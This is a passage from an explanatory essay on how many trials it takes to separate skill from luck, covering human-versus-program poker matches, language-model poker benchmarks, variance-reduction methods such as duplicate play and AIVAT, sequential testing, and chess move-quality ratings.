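The best group's hands came out ahead 75% of the time at 1,471 hands. The researchers chose 75% because, as in Heeb's analysis, it corresponds to a skill share of one half. Playing 1,500 hands at a single table takes 19 to 25 hours at 60 to 80 hands an hour.

The figure applies to a contest between composites of the best and worst few hundred players in a group of more than 36,000, whose win rates differed by 21.2 bb/100 on average. Comparing the best and worst tenths instead of hundredths raised the number of hands to 6,512. The 75% standard is also modest, since even at 1,500 hands the better group trailed by more than 10 bb/100 in 16% of the simulations.

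Potter van Loon and colleagues think Heeb's number is too low because he measured each player's style and results over the same hands. Someone who gets strong cards will bet aggressively and win, so luck can raise both the skill score and the profit. Their simulation avoids this by choosing players in one period and testing them in another. They consider 1,500 hands a conservative figure because the two groups had mostly played against other people rather than each other, and the 1,000-hand minimum left out most beginners. But the simulation draws hands one at a time, so it ignores any connection between successive hands, such as reckless play after a big loss. They acknowledge that this could make the true number higher.

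Three differences explain the gap between their 1,471 hands and the 508,000 hands of the standard test. The simulation's results fit a standard deviation of about 85 big blinds per 100 hands, close to the 88 in the Pluribus match. Reducing the skill gap from 21.2 to 5 bb/100 multiplies the hands needed by (21.2/5)², or 18. Being ahead 75% of the time requires a true gap of 0.67 standard errors, while getting a significant result in 80% of tests requires 2.80, which multiplies the hands by another 17. Using a standard deviation of 90 instead of 85 adds about 12%. Multiplying 1,471 by all three factors gives about 510,000, which matches the standard test's figure apart from rounding.

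### Reliability depends on the field

Both calculations assume a known gap between two players. Someone reading a leaderboard doesn't know the gaps, and how much of the ranking they should believe depends on how widely skill varies across the whole field.

Let T be a player's true win rate and X the win rate observed over n trials. Then X = T + e, where e is luck. Across the field, T has a standard deviation of τ, and e has a standard deviation of σ/√n. If luck is unrelated to skill, the variances add:

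Var(X) = τ² + σ²/n

Reliability is the share of this variance that comes from skill:

reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

It is also the correlation to expect between two separate records of n trials by the same players, because they share T but not the luck. (The R* measure from the fantasy sports research estimates the same quantity for contests that players either win or lose.)

Reliability reaches one half when luck and skill contribute equally to the variance in players' average results, which happens after n = σ²/τ² blocks of 100 hands. If σ, the standard deviation of a player's result over one block, is 90 big blinds, and τ, the standard deviation of true win rates across players, is 10 big blinds per 100 hands, this takes 81 blocks, or 8,100 hands. If τ is 2 big blinds per 100 hands, it takes 202,500 hands.

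| Spread of true skill, τ (bb/100) | Hands for a reliability of one half | Reliability after 10,000 hands | Chance that the better of two random players is ahead after 10,000 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,025 | 0.83 | 87% |
| 10 | 8,100 | 0.55 | 77% |
| 5 | 32,400 | 0.24 | 66% |
| 2 | 202,500 | 0.05 | 57% |

The last column equals 1/2 + arctan(τ√n/σ)/π, assuming skill and luck both follow normal curves. At a reliability of one half, this formula gives exactly 75%. The second column therefore measures the same quantity as the simulation, but for two players picked at random instead of from the extremes.

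Potter van Loon and colleagues also used each player's results over their first n hands to predict their results over the next n. The slope of that relationship is an estimate of reliability, and it was 0.07 for 1,000 hands, 0.14 for 5,000 and 0.15 for 10,000. With σ at 90, these slopes imply that τ among real players is roughly 8, 5 and 4 bb/100. The spread shrinks because a player needed at least 20,000 hands to be in the last group, and many weak players quit long before that, so the players who remained were more alike. If the spread had stayed the same between 5,000 and 10,000 hands, reliability would have risen to about 0.25 instead of 0.15.

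A ranking of nearly equal players therefore looks much like the result of a lottery, even if they are all excellent. At a τ of 2 bb/100, a 10,000-hand league table is 95% luck. Players make this worse by choosing games at their own level, which Potter van Loon and colleagues note also happens in chess, bridge and professional sport. The same should apply to AI models. If developers catch up with one another and the spread of ability halves, the reliability of an unchanged test falls from 0.55 to 0.24.

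### Claudico and Libratus

Matches between humans and poker programs usually involve two sides of similar strength, so most have been too short to show which side is better. In 2007 the University of Alberta's program Polaris played two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, at limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. The university's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* reports that the humans finished $395 ahead after 3,990 hands at $10/$20 stakes, which was not a statistically significant difference. In 2008 an improved Polaris beat a team of six professionals by three matches to two, with one tie.

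Claudico's match in 2015 was the first of its kind at no-limit hold'em, where a player can bet an entire stack at any time. Four specialists played 20,000 hands each. According to Spice and Watts, Bjorn Li won 529,033 chips, Doug Polk 213,671 and Dong Kim 70,491, while Jason Les lost 80,482. With a big blind of 100 chips, those are win rates of about 26, 11, 4 and −4 bb/100. Each had a standard error of at least 10 bb/100, so the results were only weak evidence of which of the four was best.

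The professionals' combined lead fell just short of significance at the 95% level. While the last hands were still being played, Tuomas Sandholm, who led the project, told the Los Angeles Times' *Great Read* (2015) that it was a draw. *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) reports his second argument, that the humans' lead was less than half of 1% of the $170 million in chips the players bet. Polk disagreed: "I'd say the humans have the edge."

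Sandholm's second argument is weak because, by its standard, almost every professional would tie with almost every opponent. The players bet about 21 big blinds per hand between them, so a strong professional's edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands would be only about a quarter of 1% of the total bet.

The humans' lead was statistically stronger at the halfway point than at the end. After 42,100 hands they led by 626,892 chips, or 14.9 bb/100, and Crowe (2015), in *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI*, wrote that a lead of around 600,000 was considered significant. After 80,000 hands their lead had grown to 732,713 chips but was no longer significant, because the threshold, measured in total chips, grows with the square root of the number of hands. A threshold of 600,000 after 42,100 hands becomes about 827,000 after 80,000.

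This also shows why organisers should fix the length of a match in advance. If they had stopped this one halfway, they could have announced a statistically significant human victory. Anyone who checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks significant will too often find a difference that isn't real.

Claudico lost more slowly in the second half of the match, at 2.8 big blinds per 100 hands, compared with 14.9 in the first half. Its developers suggested at the time that the program was adapting to its opponents, but the change is only about 1.1 standard errors, which luck could easily produce.

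Sandholm and Noam Brown returned in January 2017 with Libratus. Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, it beat Les, Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou by 14.7 bb/100, and it beat each of them individually. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives a final lead of 1,766,250 chips, which matches that win rate. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) reports a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that equally good sides would produce so large a lead about once in 5,000 matches. That implies a standard error of about 4 bb/100 and a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 23 bb/100.

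The p-value assumes that hands are independent and conditions stay the same. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that both sides adapted, and Libratus computed replies overnight to bet sizes its opponents had been using. The average therefore covers a program that changed during the match. The conclusion is still safe, because dependence between hands would have to nearly double the standard error before the result stopped being significant at the 95% level.

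Earlier matches between humans were much less conclusive. Ganzfried mentions two 15,000-hand challenges, in which Kim beat Nick Frame and Polk beat Ben Sulsky. Players used such results to rank themselves, and Claudico's opponents were at or near the top of those rankings. The table's figures for the two challenges are based on an assumed standard deviation of 140 big blinds per 100 hands, in line with Libratus's match. The rest are based on the reported significance levels.

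| Match | Hands | Winning margin (bb/100) | Approximate standard error (bb/100) | Margin in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim against Frame | 15,000 | 13.9 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Polk against Sulsky | 15,000 | 24.7 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Professionals against Claudico, halfway | 42,100 | 14.9 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Professionals against Claudico, final | 80,000 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| Libratus against professionals | 120,000 | 14.7 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

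*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out that Libratus's match was 50% longer than Claudico's. The extra hands helped, but the larger margin mattered more. At the win rate it achieved, Libratus would have had a statistically significant result after 80,000 hands, the length of Claudico's match.

Claudico's match was unlikely to settle a close contest. With a standard error of 5.3 bb/100, it had 80% power only for an edge of about 15 bb/100, three times what a strong professional usually wins. *DeepStack* similarly warns that even 80,000 hands may fail to separate players of considerably different skill. DeepStack's developers instead used AIVAT, the luck correction later applied to Pluribus, and could then get significant results from matches of 3,000 hands.

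### Language models at the table

Public tournaments between language models have mostly used far fewer hands than these matches. PokerBattle.ai put nine models in a $10/$20 cash game for several days in 2025. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* lists OpenAI's o3 first with a profit of $36,691, Claude Sonnet 4.5 second with $33,641 and Grok third with $28,796, after 3,799 hands each.

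The gap between first and second is $3,050, or 152.5 big blinds, which over 3,799 hands is 4.0 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). If the standard deviation is 90 bb/100, the standard error is 14.6 bb/100 for each model's win rate and about 21 for the difference between two models. Two equally good models would finish at least this far apart about 85% of the time. Detecting a true gap of this size would take nearly 800,000 hands from each model.

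The real standard error was probably larger because the stacks became very deep. Each model bought in for 100 big blinds, but winners kept their chips on the table, and the most a player can lose in one hand grows with the stack. Van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* describes a hand in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, holding a pair of queens, put in 500 big blinds against o3's pair of aces. Winning or losing that much changes a model's win rate for the whole tournament by 13 bb/100, more than three times the gap between first and second. The account implies that o3 won the hand, and without that $10,000 it would have finished third. If deep stacks raised σ to 150, the standard error of the difference would be about 34 bb/100.

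TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* attributes o3's victory to its having played the most consistently. But TechPlugged's *OpenAI's o3 beats Google, Meta, and Grok in an all-AI poker tournament* notes that o3 won three of the five largest pots, which could also result from a week of good luck. Victoria Livschitz, a poker player who analysed the hands, warned that 3,800 were too few for firm conclusions about the players, though she thought they were enough to identify patterns in their play.

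The tournament does give some evidence about which model was weakest. Meta's Llama 4 lost its entire bankroll of $100,000, or 5,000 big blinds, while playing more than 60% of its hands and rarely folding. That money came to an average of $12,500 for each of the other eight models, so the winners' profits partly measure how well they did against one very weak opponent.

*LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026) had six models play two-player matches of 1,000 hands, so each model played 5,000 hands. That is only slightly more than in PokerBattle.ai, but the results were much further apart, from +143 bb/100 for OpenAI's model to −318 for DeepSeek's. The models played wildly and went broke 368 times between them, so suppose σ was 300 big blinds per 100 hands. The standard error of each win rate would then be 42, and the observed spread of 168 would imply a reliability of about 0.94. Without DeepSeek's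 result, the spread falls to 70 and the reliability to about 0.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash finished less than 3 bb/100 apart, which is too close to show which played better.

Ohanian suggests that professionals need 50,000 to 100,000 hands to establish a win rate. That is reasonable for a rough ranking of a mixed field, but too few to reliably confirm an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

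In *Poker Arena* (2026), seven models played 50 tournaments, and a Claude model won 14 of them, about twice an equal share. It gained 15,730 chips overall, with a 95% interval from 6,720 to 26,351. Moonshot's Kimi lost 12,558 chips, and its interval lay entirely below zero. The four models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba finished within 2,000 chips of one another, and *Poker Arena* treats them as tied. That is right for a ranking, but the data don't show that the four are equally good. The largest gap among them averages 37 chips per tournament, while a single tournament typically changed a model's total by several hundred. If that gap is real, confirming it would take thousands of tournaments.

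Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) calls the results of its 100-hand games "extremely noisy", since a model can win under one seating order and go out early under another. To reduce this noise, its first ten models played ten sets of shuffled decks in ten different seating orders, for 10,000 hands in total. Each later model played at least 50 games. With 50 games, or at most 5,000 hands, a raw win rate would have a standard error of about 13 bb/100. Vals AI instead rates models by finishing order and reuses some decks, so this figure does not apply exactly, but it is still a reason for caution about the reported drop of seven places from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and the "recovery" to first place for GPT-5.2.

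Kaggle Game Arena, a platform for contests between AI models that Google DeepMind helped launch, added two-player no-limit hold'em in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes a leaderboard and a separate knockout for its top eight models. The leaderboard is the better guide to skill if it is based on many more hands, because one bad match eliminates a model from the knockout.

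Suppose ten models each play 20,000 hands against every other model, for 900,000 hands in total and 180,000 per model. At a standard deviation of 130 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), typical of the two-player game, each model's overall win rate has a standard error of about 3 bb/100. With raw chip counts, even a leaderboard this large could reliably separate two models only if their true overall win rates differed by at least 12 or 13 bb/100. For any single pairing, the standard error is about 9 bb/100, so a model that truly beats its opponent by 5 bb/100 would still lose the 20,000-hand match almost 30% of the time.

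## How can luck be taken out of a result?

An evaluator can often reduce the effect of luck faster by measuring some of the luck in each trial and subtracting it than by running more trials. Statisticians call this variance reduction because it makes the estimate less noisy. Poker researchers have taken it furthest, and with their best methods a few thousand hands can be as informative as more than a hundred thousand without them.

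### Giving both players the same cards

The simplest method is duplicate play. Two players play a hand, swap seats and play the same deal again, so each holds both sets of cards once. People would remember the deal, so human matches use teams of two, with teammates playing opposite sides of the same deal at separate tables. Language models don't need teammates for this because they can start the second hand with no record of the first.

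Suppose player A wins X chips with one set of cards, and B then wins Y chips with the same set. A's total over the two hands is X − Y, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if cards that are good for A tend to be good for B too. If X and Y each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of X − Y is 2σ²(1 − ρ). It would be 2σ² if the two hands were played with fresh cards. Duplicate play therefore reduces the number of hands needed by a fraction ρ, so it halves the number if ρ is 0.5 and saves nothing if ρ is 0.

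The correlation ρ is high in games where the cards largely determine the result, whoever holds them. In poker they often don't, because the same deal can end in an early fold at one table and a bet of every chip at the other. For two players with identical strategies, ρ is exactly the cards' share of the variance in a hand's profit. Cloud and Laber typically found that share to be 2% or less, so duplicate play would reduce the number of hands such players need by about 2% at most. The reduction could be larger if the neural network behind the estimate missed some of the cards' effect. Most of the luck in poker comes from the way cards and bets combine, so removing it requires following each hand step by step.

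### Subtracting the luck of a roll

In backgammon, for example, the luck of a roll is the value of the position after it minus the average value over all 36 possible rolls.

Suppose a backgammon player has two pieces left, each two steps from leaving the board, and will lose on the opponent's next turn unless both come off now. A win scores 1 and a loss scores 0. Of the 36 possible rolls, 26 remove both pieces and win. The other ten, which combine a 1 with a higher number, leave one piece behind. Before the roll, the position is worth 26/36, or about 0.72. A winning roll has luck of 1 − 0.72 = +0.28, and a losing roll has luck of 0 − 0.72 = −0.72. Subtracting the luck from the result gives 0.72 in both cases.

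The luck averages zero over all the rolls, since 26 × 0.28 and 10 × 0.72 are equal apart from rounding. Subtracting it therefore leaves the expected score unchanged. In this position, the subtraction also removes all the variation, so a single game gives the score the player would average over thousands of games.

The luck of the roll is a control variate, meaning a quantity that moves with the result and has an average the evaluator already knows. Kim and Sandholm give the general form. If v is the raw result, w is the control variate and ω is its known average, the corrected result is

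v − c(w − ω)

for any constant c. With the best choice of c, the variance falls to (1 − r²) times its original value, where r is the correlation between v and w. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, which saves about four-fifths of the trials. A correlation of 0.99 leaves 2%, which makes each trial worth 50. With c set to 1, as in the backgammon example, a control variate that has little to do with the result adds noise instead of removing it.

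### From dice to bluffs

AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool), the method used to rescore the Pluribus match, extends this idea to every random step in a poker hand for which the evaluator knows the probabilities. A small invented game shows how it works.

A program and its opponent each put in one chip. The program receives a good card or a bad card with equal probability. With the good card, it always bets another chip. With the bad card, it bluffs half the time by making the same bet, and otherwise folds and loses its chip. If the opponent calls a bet, the program wins 2 chips with the good card and loses 2 with the bad one. If the opponent folds, the program wins 1.

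The evaluator knows the program's strategy but not the opponent's, and guesses that the opponent calls half of all bets. On that guess, a bet with the good card is worth 1.5 chips, a bluff is worth −0.5, and giving up is worth −1. The bad card is worth −0.75, the average of bluffing and giving up. Before the deal, the game is worth 0.375, the average of the two cards' values.

The evaluator can now correct for the deal. The good card has luck of 1.5 − 0.375 = +1.125, and the bad card has luck of −1.125. An older method called MIVAT makes only this kind of correction. AIVAT also treats the program's own choices as luck, because the program picks at random with known probabilities, like a die. A bluff has luck of −0.5 − (−0.75) = +0.25, and giving up has luck of −0.25. AIVAT doesn't correct for the opponent's decision, because the evaluator doesn't know its probabilities.

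Suppose the guess was wrong and the opponent in fact always calls.

| What happens | Probability | Raw result | Luck of the card | Luck of the choice | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good card, bet | 1/2 | +2 | +1.125 | 0 | +0.875 |
| Bad card, bluff | 1/4 | −2 | −1.125 | +0.25 | −1.125 |
| Bad card, give up | 1/4 | −1 | −1.125 | −0.25 | +0.375 |

The raw and corrected results both average +0.25 chips, but the correction lowers the standard deviation from 1.79 to 0.82, so the evaluator needs about a fifth as many hands for the same precision.

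The wrong guess caused no bias, because each kind of luck averages zero whatever values are used to calculate it, but it made the corrected results less precise. If the evaluator had guessed that the opponent always calls, every corrected result would have been exactly 0.25. If the evaluator had swapped the values of the two cards, the average would still have been 0.25, but the standard deviation would have been 2.9, higher than with no correction.

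AIVAT also uses the fact that the opponent can't see the program's private cards. In the invented game, the opponent would have called the bet whichever card the program held. The program bets with the good card twice as often as with the bad one, so it holds the good card in two-thirds of called bets. The evaluator can therefore score every called bet as 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × (−2) = +0.67, regardless of the actual card. AIVAT averages in this way over all the private hands the program could have held, and applies its other corrections to those averages.

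*AIVAT* measured how much each step reduced the variance over a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em between programs. The uncorrected standard deviation was 26.0 chips per hand. Correcting for the cards lowered it to 21.3, and averaging over hidden hands as well brought it to 16.1. It fell to 8.1 when the known player's choices were also corrected for. Together the steps cut the variance about tenfold, even though the values used for the corrections came from a crude approximation of the game.

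Corrections remove much more luck when the values are accurate. In Leduc hold'em, a version of poker small enough for researchers to solve, near-perfect values reduced the standard deviation from 3.5 chips to 0.006. When one player called or raised at random, the same values reduced it from 5.8 to 1.4 if the evaluator corrected for only the sensible player's choices, and to 1.8 if the evaluator corrected for both players' choices. The values were based on sensible play, so correcting for the random player's choices added noise.

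### Why the values must be fixed in advance

The luck averages to zero only if the evaluator sets the values without looking at the hands being scored. An evaluator who adjusts the values after seeing the hands can choose corrections that cancel whatever happened.

Kim and Sandholm demonstrated this on the 10,000 public hands from the Pluribus match by letting an optimiser pick a separate value for every situation that had come up. When it minimised the variance, all fourteen players appeared to be winning more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible because each player's chips come from the others. When it maximised statistical significance instead, Pluribus appeared to be winning by 93 standard errors with one set of values and losing by 95 with another. They used the match data only as an example and did not criticise the original analysis.

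According to *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026), a less strict rule is enough. The values for a hand can depend on earlier hands, as long as the evaluator sets them before that hand begins. The paper tested this in simulated Leduc hold'em, with starting values that misjudged the opponent. Estimating the win rate to within 0.1 chips took 3,078 hands when those values stayed fixed and 2,280 when they improved during the match. It would have taken 1,786 hands with perfect values, and the raw results were still not precise enough after 8,192.

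Kim and Sandholm also proposed giving less weight to hands whose values are uncertain. On the Pluribus data, this gave a standard error of 7.5 bb/100, compared with 8.8 for the raw results, which reduces the number of hands needed by about 27%. They report a reduction of 43%, but that is relative to their own unweighted correction, which had a standard error of 9.9. Weighting can introduce bias if the uncertain hands are more or less profitable than the rest, though they estimated that the bias was small, at about 0.3 bb/100.

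### DeepStack and Pluribus

AIVAT's first big test was DeepStack's match against 33 professionals in late 2016. Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 49.2 bb/100 in chips, with a 95% interval of 22.0 either way. The corrected figure was 48.6, give or take 4.0. DeepStack's own neural network supplied the values, and *AIVAT* credits them with reducing the standard deviation by 85%. Since 1/0.15² is about 44, one corrected hand was worth 44 raw ones. (The two published intervals imply a smaller gain, of about 30 times.)

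The correction made the most difference to the results against individuals. Eleven professionals finished the requested 3,000 hands. Counting chips alone, DeepStack lost to three of them and was significantly ahead of only four. After correction, it was ahead of all eleven, and significantly ahead of ten. Martin Sturc beat DeepStack by 51.5 bb/100, but the corrected estimate has DeepStack winning by 7.0, with a margin of error of 11.9. Luck had helped DeepStack against Phil Laak, and correcting for it reduced DeepStack's lead from 77.4 to 21.2.

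DeepStack's opponents may not have been at their best. They described themselves as professionals, and two-thirds of them did not finish. Only the top three finishers won prizes, so players who fell behind had less reason to try hard.

DeepStack's developers also used AIVAT on matches that ended when one side ran out of chips. Each match is either a win or a loss, like an attempt at a pass-or-fail task. DeepStack won 14 of 28, a win rate of 50%, plus or minus about 20 points. The developers used DeepStack's share of all the chips in play as the value of a position, because it is a good guide to the chance of winning. The corrected win rate was 59%, plus or minus 1.8 points. Getting that precision from raw results would have taken nearly 3,000 matches.

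For Pluribus, AIVAT reduced the standard error from 8.8 bb/100 to 2.5, making each hand as informative as about twelve uncorrected ones. This required access to the program's probabilities, which Kim and Sandholm didn't have, so they could correct only for the cards. With an older way of learning the values, their correction gave a standard error of 8.5, barely better than the uncorrected figure. For the second Pluribus experiment, Synced (2019) reports a standard error of 1.5 bb/100 after correction, so the program's lead was just over two standard errors.

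### Ranking language models with the GTO Wizard Benchmark

The GTO Wizard Benchmark, which Provost and colleagues released in March 2026, uses AIVAT in a public test of 5,000 hands per model. The evaluators know the strategy of their own program, GTO Wizard AI, but not the language model's, so they correct for the cards and their program's choices.

Provost and colleagues say the correction makes each hand as informative as about ten uncorrected ones. Later measurements are higher. *PokerSkill* (2026), a paper on helping language models play poker, reports a figure of about 30 for the same platform, so 5,000 corrected hands are as informative as 150,000 uncorrected ones. Li and colleagues found a median of 54 across 15 language-model set-ups, with a range of 24 to 86. The figure seems to depend on how the model plays, so an evaluator should calculate it for each model.

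Even with this help, the benchmark can't rank its two leaders. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.3 lost 16 ± 3 bb/100 and GPT-5.4 lost 17.8 ± 3.7. The paper describes the ± figures only as "the standard deviation of the match". If they are standard errors, the gap of 1.8 has a standard error of √(3² + 3.7²) = 4.8, and two equally good models would finish at least 1.8 apart about 70% of the time. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error of the gap is 2.4, and equally good models would still finish at least 1.8 apart almost half the time.

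On the first reading, detecting a true gap of 1.8 bb/100 with 80% power would take about 274,000 hands from each model. That would cost around $160,000 in total at the paper's rates, which were $1,041 for 5,000 hands from GPT-5.3 and $1,915 for 5,000 from GPT-5.4. The results also don't separate GPT-5.3 from its own lower reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.5, though they do separate it from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost 30.8 ± 4.5 bb/100.

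Removing luck doesn't help the benchmark detect the predictable habits that GTO Wizard AI never exploits. A player's exploitability is the most it could lose to an opponent who took full advantage of those habits, and *DeepStack* gives an example of how little match results can reveal about it. Slumbot and Act1, two of the best poker programs of 2016, finished within 2 bb/100 of each other head to head, too close to tell apart. Yet a method that searches for profitable replies, given full knowledge of a program's probabilities, could win at least 402 bb/100 from Slumbot and at least 330 from Act1, while a player who folds every hand loses only 75. The same method lost when it played DeepStack. Running it on a language model would require learning how the model plays every hand it could hold in each situation, which would take far more queries than playing a match.

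### Checking the score before the end

Playing a fixed number of hands wastes money when the answer is clear early. But stopping as soon as the lead looks significant, as the organisers of Claudico's match could have done at halfway, raises the false positive rate above the stated 5%, because each extra check is another chance for a lead due to luck to look significant. If an evaluator kept playing and checking indefinitely, they would eventually find a "significant" difference between two identical players.

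Li and colleagues measured the effect by pooling 71,439 corrected hands from language-model agents and shifting the results so that the true average was zero. They drew 2,000 simulated records of 5,000 hands each and checked a 95% interval after every hand from the 30th onwards. In 61% of the records, the interval excluded zero at some point. Half of these false positives came within the first 59 hands.

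Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test. The evaluator chooses two hypotheses in advance, for example that, ignoring draws, a new chess program wins 50% of its games against the old one, or that it wins 55%. After each game, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far are under the second hypothesis than under the first. The ratio starts at 1. Each win multiplies it by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and each loss by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. The evaluator accepts the new program if the ratio reaches 19 and rejects it if the ratio falls to 1/19.

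Checking the ratio after every game doesn't invalidate the test. The ratio starts at 1, and if the two programs are equally good, each game is as likely to raise it by 10% as to lower it by 10%, so its average stays at 1 however long the match lasts. A positive quantity that behaves this way has at most a 1 in 19 chance, or about 5%, of ever reaching 19. The same argument in reverse limits the chance of rejecting a program that really wins 55% of its games.

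The test also takes fewer games on average, about 530 if either hypothesis is true, compared with about 1,080 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. If the true win rate is halfway between the two hypothesised rates, the average rises to about 860, and an unlucky match can run longer than the fixed-length test. Fishtest, the volunteer computing network that checks proposed changes to the chess program Stockfish, uses a version of Wald's test. As in duplicate play, it also runs each opening twice with the colours reversed and scores the two games as a pair.

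With Wald's test, the evaluator chooses between two hypotheses named at the start. An evaluator who wants an estimate can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough that, 95% of the time, every one of them contains the true value. Statisticians call such methods anytime-valid because the evaluator can stop whenever the interval is narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, while intervals from the main formula that Li and colleagues use extend at least about 3.0. The same precision therefore takes at least 2.4 times as many hands as it would with an ordinary interval calculated once at the end.

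AV-AIVAT combines confidence sequences with AIVAT. In the paper's main result, it took a median of 74 times as many hands with raw scores as with corrected scores before the interval was narrow enough to stop. The target was only ±1 big blind per hand (±100 bb/100), which is twenty times a strong professional's edge. With corrected scores, the interval narrowed to ±50 bb/100 after a median of 57 hands. A tenfold narrower interval takes at least a hundred times as many hands, so reaching ±5 bb/100, the size of that edge, would take at least 5,700.

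The interval behind these savings is an approximation that works best with a lot of data, and it was wrong too often. With a nominal error rate of 5%, it missed the true average of the corrected scores in 12% of one set of simulated runs. In the leaderboard simulation, it produced false positives in 10% of the records, which is far better than 61% but still twice the nominal rate. It did detect real differences quickly. It found an edge of 20 bb/100 in every simulated record, after a median of 173 hands, and an edge of 10 bb/100 in 81% of records within 5,000 hands.

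Li and colleagues also tried an exact interval, which had no false positives in the same simulation. But correcting for luck hardly helped the test stop sooner, since raw scores needed only 1.37 times as many hands as corrected ones. An exact guarantee has to allow for very rare, very large results, and a player can win or lose 200 big blinds in a single hand. The interval's half-width after n hands is therefore at least 4B ln(2/α)/n, where B is the largest possible result and α is the error rate. With B at 200 and α at 0.05, reaching ±1 big blind per hand takes at least 2,950 hands, however little the results vary. The interval also isn't strictly exact for hold'em, because nobody has proved a limit on how large a corrected result can be.

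### What carries over to AI agents

The principle of duplicate play works for AI agents. An evaluator comparing two agents can give both the same task instances, with the same files, instructions and simulated customers. If some instances are harder than others, the two agents' results will be correlated, which makes the difference between their scores less noisy. On the coding test HumanEval, two models need a gap of 11 points to be told apart if their results are independent, but only 8 points if their results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5.

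Running both agents with the same random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulation's random events, can help in the same way. The benefit lasts only while the agents behave alike, because the two simulations may diverge once one agent opens a different file or asks the customer a different question. Using the same seed for the models' sampling does little, because two models assign different probabilities to each token. The evaluator also needs many different seeds, since a comparison on one seed may not hold on another.

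Neither method reduces the luck in one agent's repeated attempts at one task. For example, an evaluator measuring how often a model completes a particular cyberattack has no second set of results to subtract.

Control variates, which can correct backgammon results for the luck of the dice, also work in AI evaluations when the evaluator knows the odds of a random event, such as which tasks are drawn. Suppose an evaluator draws 50 tasks at random from a pool of 1,000. Earlier models solved an average of 50% of the whole pool but 56% of the 50 tasks drawn, so the sample was easier than the pool. The evaluator can subtract up to 6 points from the new model's score, depending on how closely its results track those of the earlier models.

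Sequential tests need only independent attempts and a stable success rate. They may work better for agents than for poker, because one pass-or-fail result can't be far larger than the others. For a success rate, the minimum half-width of the exact interval is 2 ln(2/α)/n, so reaching ±10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes at least 74 attempts. An ordinary interval of that width needs 96 attempts when the success rate is 50%, so the minimum that made the exact interval so slow to narrow in poker would rarely matter.

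A full version of AIVAT would be much harder to build. Developers can supply part of the required information by recording the probability their model gave to each token, just as DeepStack's developers knew how often their program would bluff. But websites and human users respond with unknown probabilities, so AIVAT could not correct for luck in their responses, as with a poker opponent's decisions.

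The main obstacle is the lack of a trusted value function, the rule that gives each position its value. For an agent, this function would have to estimate the chance of success from any point in the task, such as a half-finished software repair. A poor function would not bias the result if the evaluator settled on it beforehand, but its noise would accumulate over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, and the correction at each step has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The total error would then have a standard deviation of 2 × √1,000, or about 63 points. A single pass-or-fail result has a standard deviation of at most 50 points, so the correction would add more noise than it removed. Few agent tasks have a running score that predicts success as reliably as the chip count predicted the winner in DeepStack's win-or-lose matches.

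## When can decisions or partial progress be scored instead of results?

Decision scores can replace results when the judge is stronger than the player and each score reflects how much the decision affects the outcome. Partial progress is useful when a model almost never completes the whole task. But estimating an overall success rate from it requires strong assumptions, and in the most direct test, the estimates were too low.

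### Rating chess players by their moves

A chess game has only one result, but it contains dozens of decisions that can be scored. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, points out that a professional who plays 50 games in a year makes about 1,500 important moves. The quality of a player's moves also depends less on the opponent than the result does, because an opponent's blunder can give a player the win without improving that player's own moves.

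Regan and Haworth (2011) built a rating method on this idea in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*. They used the chess program Rybka 3 to evaluate the available moves in more than 6,000 games. They grouped the games by the players' Elo rating, the standard chess scale, on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. For each group, they fitted a model that gives every available move a probability based on how much worse it is than the best one. The model's two parameters describe how small a difference in value the players notice and how reliably they avoid moves they recognise as worse. To rate a new set of games, an analyst fits the same two parameters to those games and finds the corresponding Elo rating.

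In chess games from 2006 to 2009, players rated 2700 chose the program's top-ranked move 56% of the time and lost an average of 0.056 pawns per move, on a scale that shrinks errors when one side is well ahead. Players rated 1600 chose it 43% of the time and lost 0.137. Between those levels, the average loss rose almost steadily as ratings fell. Games from the 1970s and 1990s gave similar figures, so a given rating meant about the same quality of play in each period. Results alone can't show this, because players only face their contemporaries.

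Scoring moves instead of game results adds less precision than the number of extra observations suggests. By Regan's conversion, a difference of 100 Elo points corresponds to only about 0.0065 pawns per move, which is hard to detect because scores vary much more from one move to the next. For 1,636 moves from a tournament at Linares in 2000, the 95% interval was about ±83 Elo points, or ±116 after Regan's suggested allowance for model error. By the usual Elo formula, the results of 50 games against opponents of known rating, half of them draws, give an interval of about ±70 points. The 1,500 moves in those 50 games are therefore no more informative about a player's rating than the results. The main advantage of scoring moves is that the opponents' ratings don't need to be known.

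### What the judge has to get right

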